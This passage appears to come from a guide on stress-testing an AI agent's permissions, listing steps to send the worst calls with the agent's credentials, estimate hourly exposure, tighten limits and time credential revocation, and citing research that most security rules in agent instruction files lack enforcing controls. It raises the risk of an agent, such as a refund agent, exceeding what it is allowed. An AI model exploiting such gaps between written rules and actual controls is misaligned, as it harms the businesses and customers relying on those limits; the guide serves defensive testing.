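3. Use the agent's credentials to send the worst calls by hand, and record which ones the system accepts.
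4. Multiply the largest accepted action by the number possible in an hour, then by the hours until someone would notice.
5. Lower one limit or remove one permission that afternoon, and send the same calls again.
6. Revoke the credentials, time how long it takes and confirm that the next call fails.
7. Write one page with the date, the model's exact name, the exposure, the remaining gaps, their owners and the events that require a new test.

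The second step will probably find many gaps. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) makes the same comparison for 481 public instruction files, such as the CLAUDE.md files that developers write for coding agents. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control.

If there's time left, the team can run a few dozen requests through the agent and check the payment log after each one. Model fees are unlikely to be an obstacle, since 123 runs cost Sadon and colleagues between $4 and $162, depending on the model. Writing realistic cases takes longer, so the team should start with requests that could break the rule.

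A team can't measure a classifier's miss rate, try every route or rehearse the loss of a provider in a day, so it should mark these checks "not tested". For the refund agent, sending one $450 refund by hand would have exposed the most serious gap, and the team could have lowered the limit to $200 the same afternoon.
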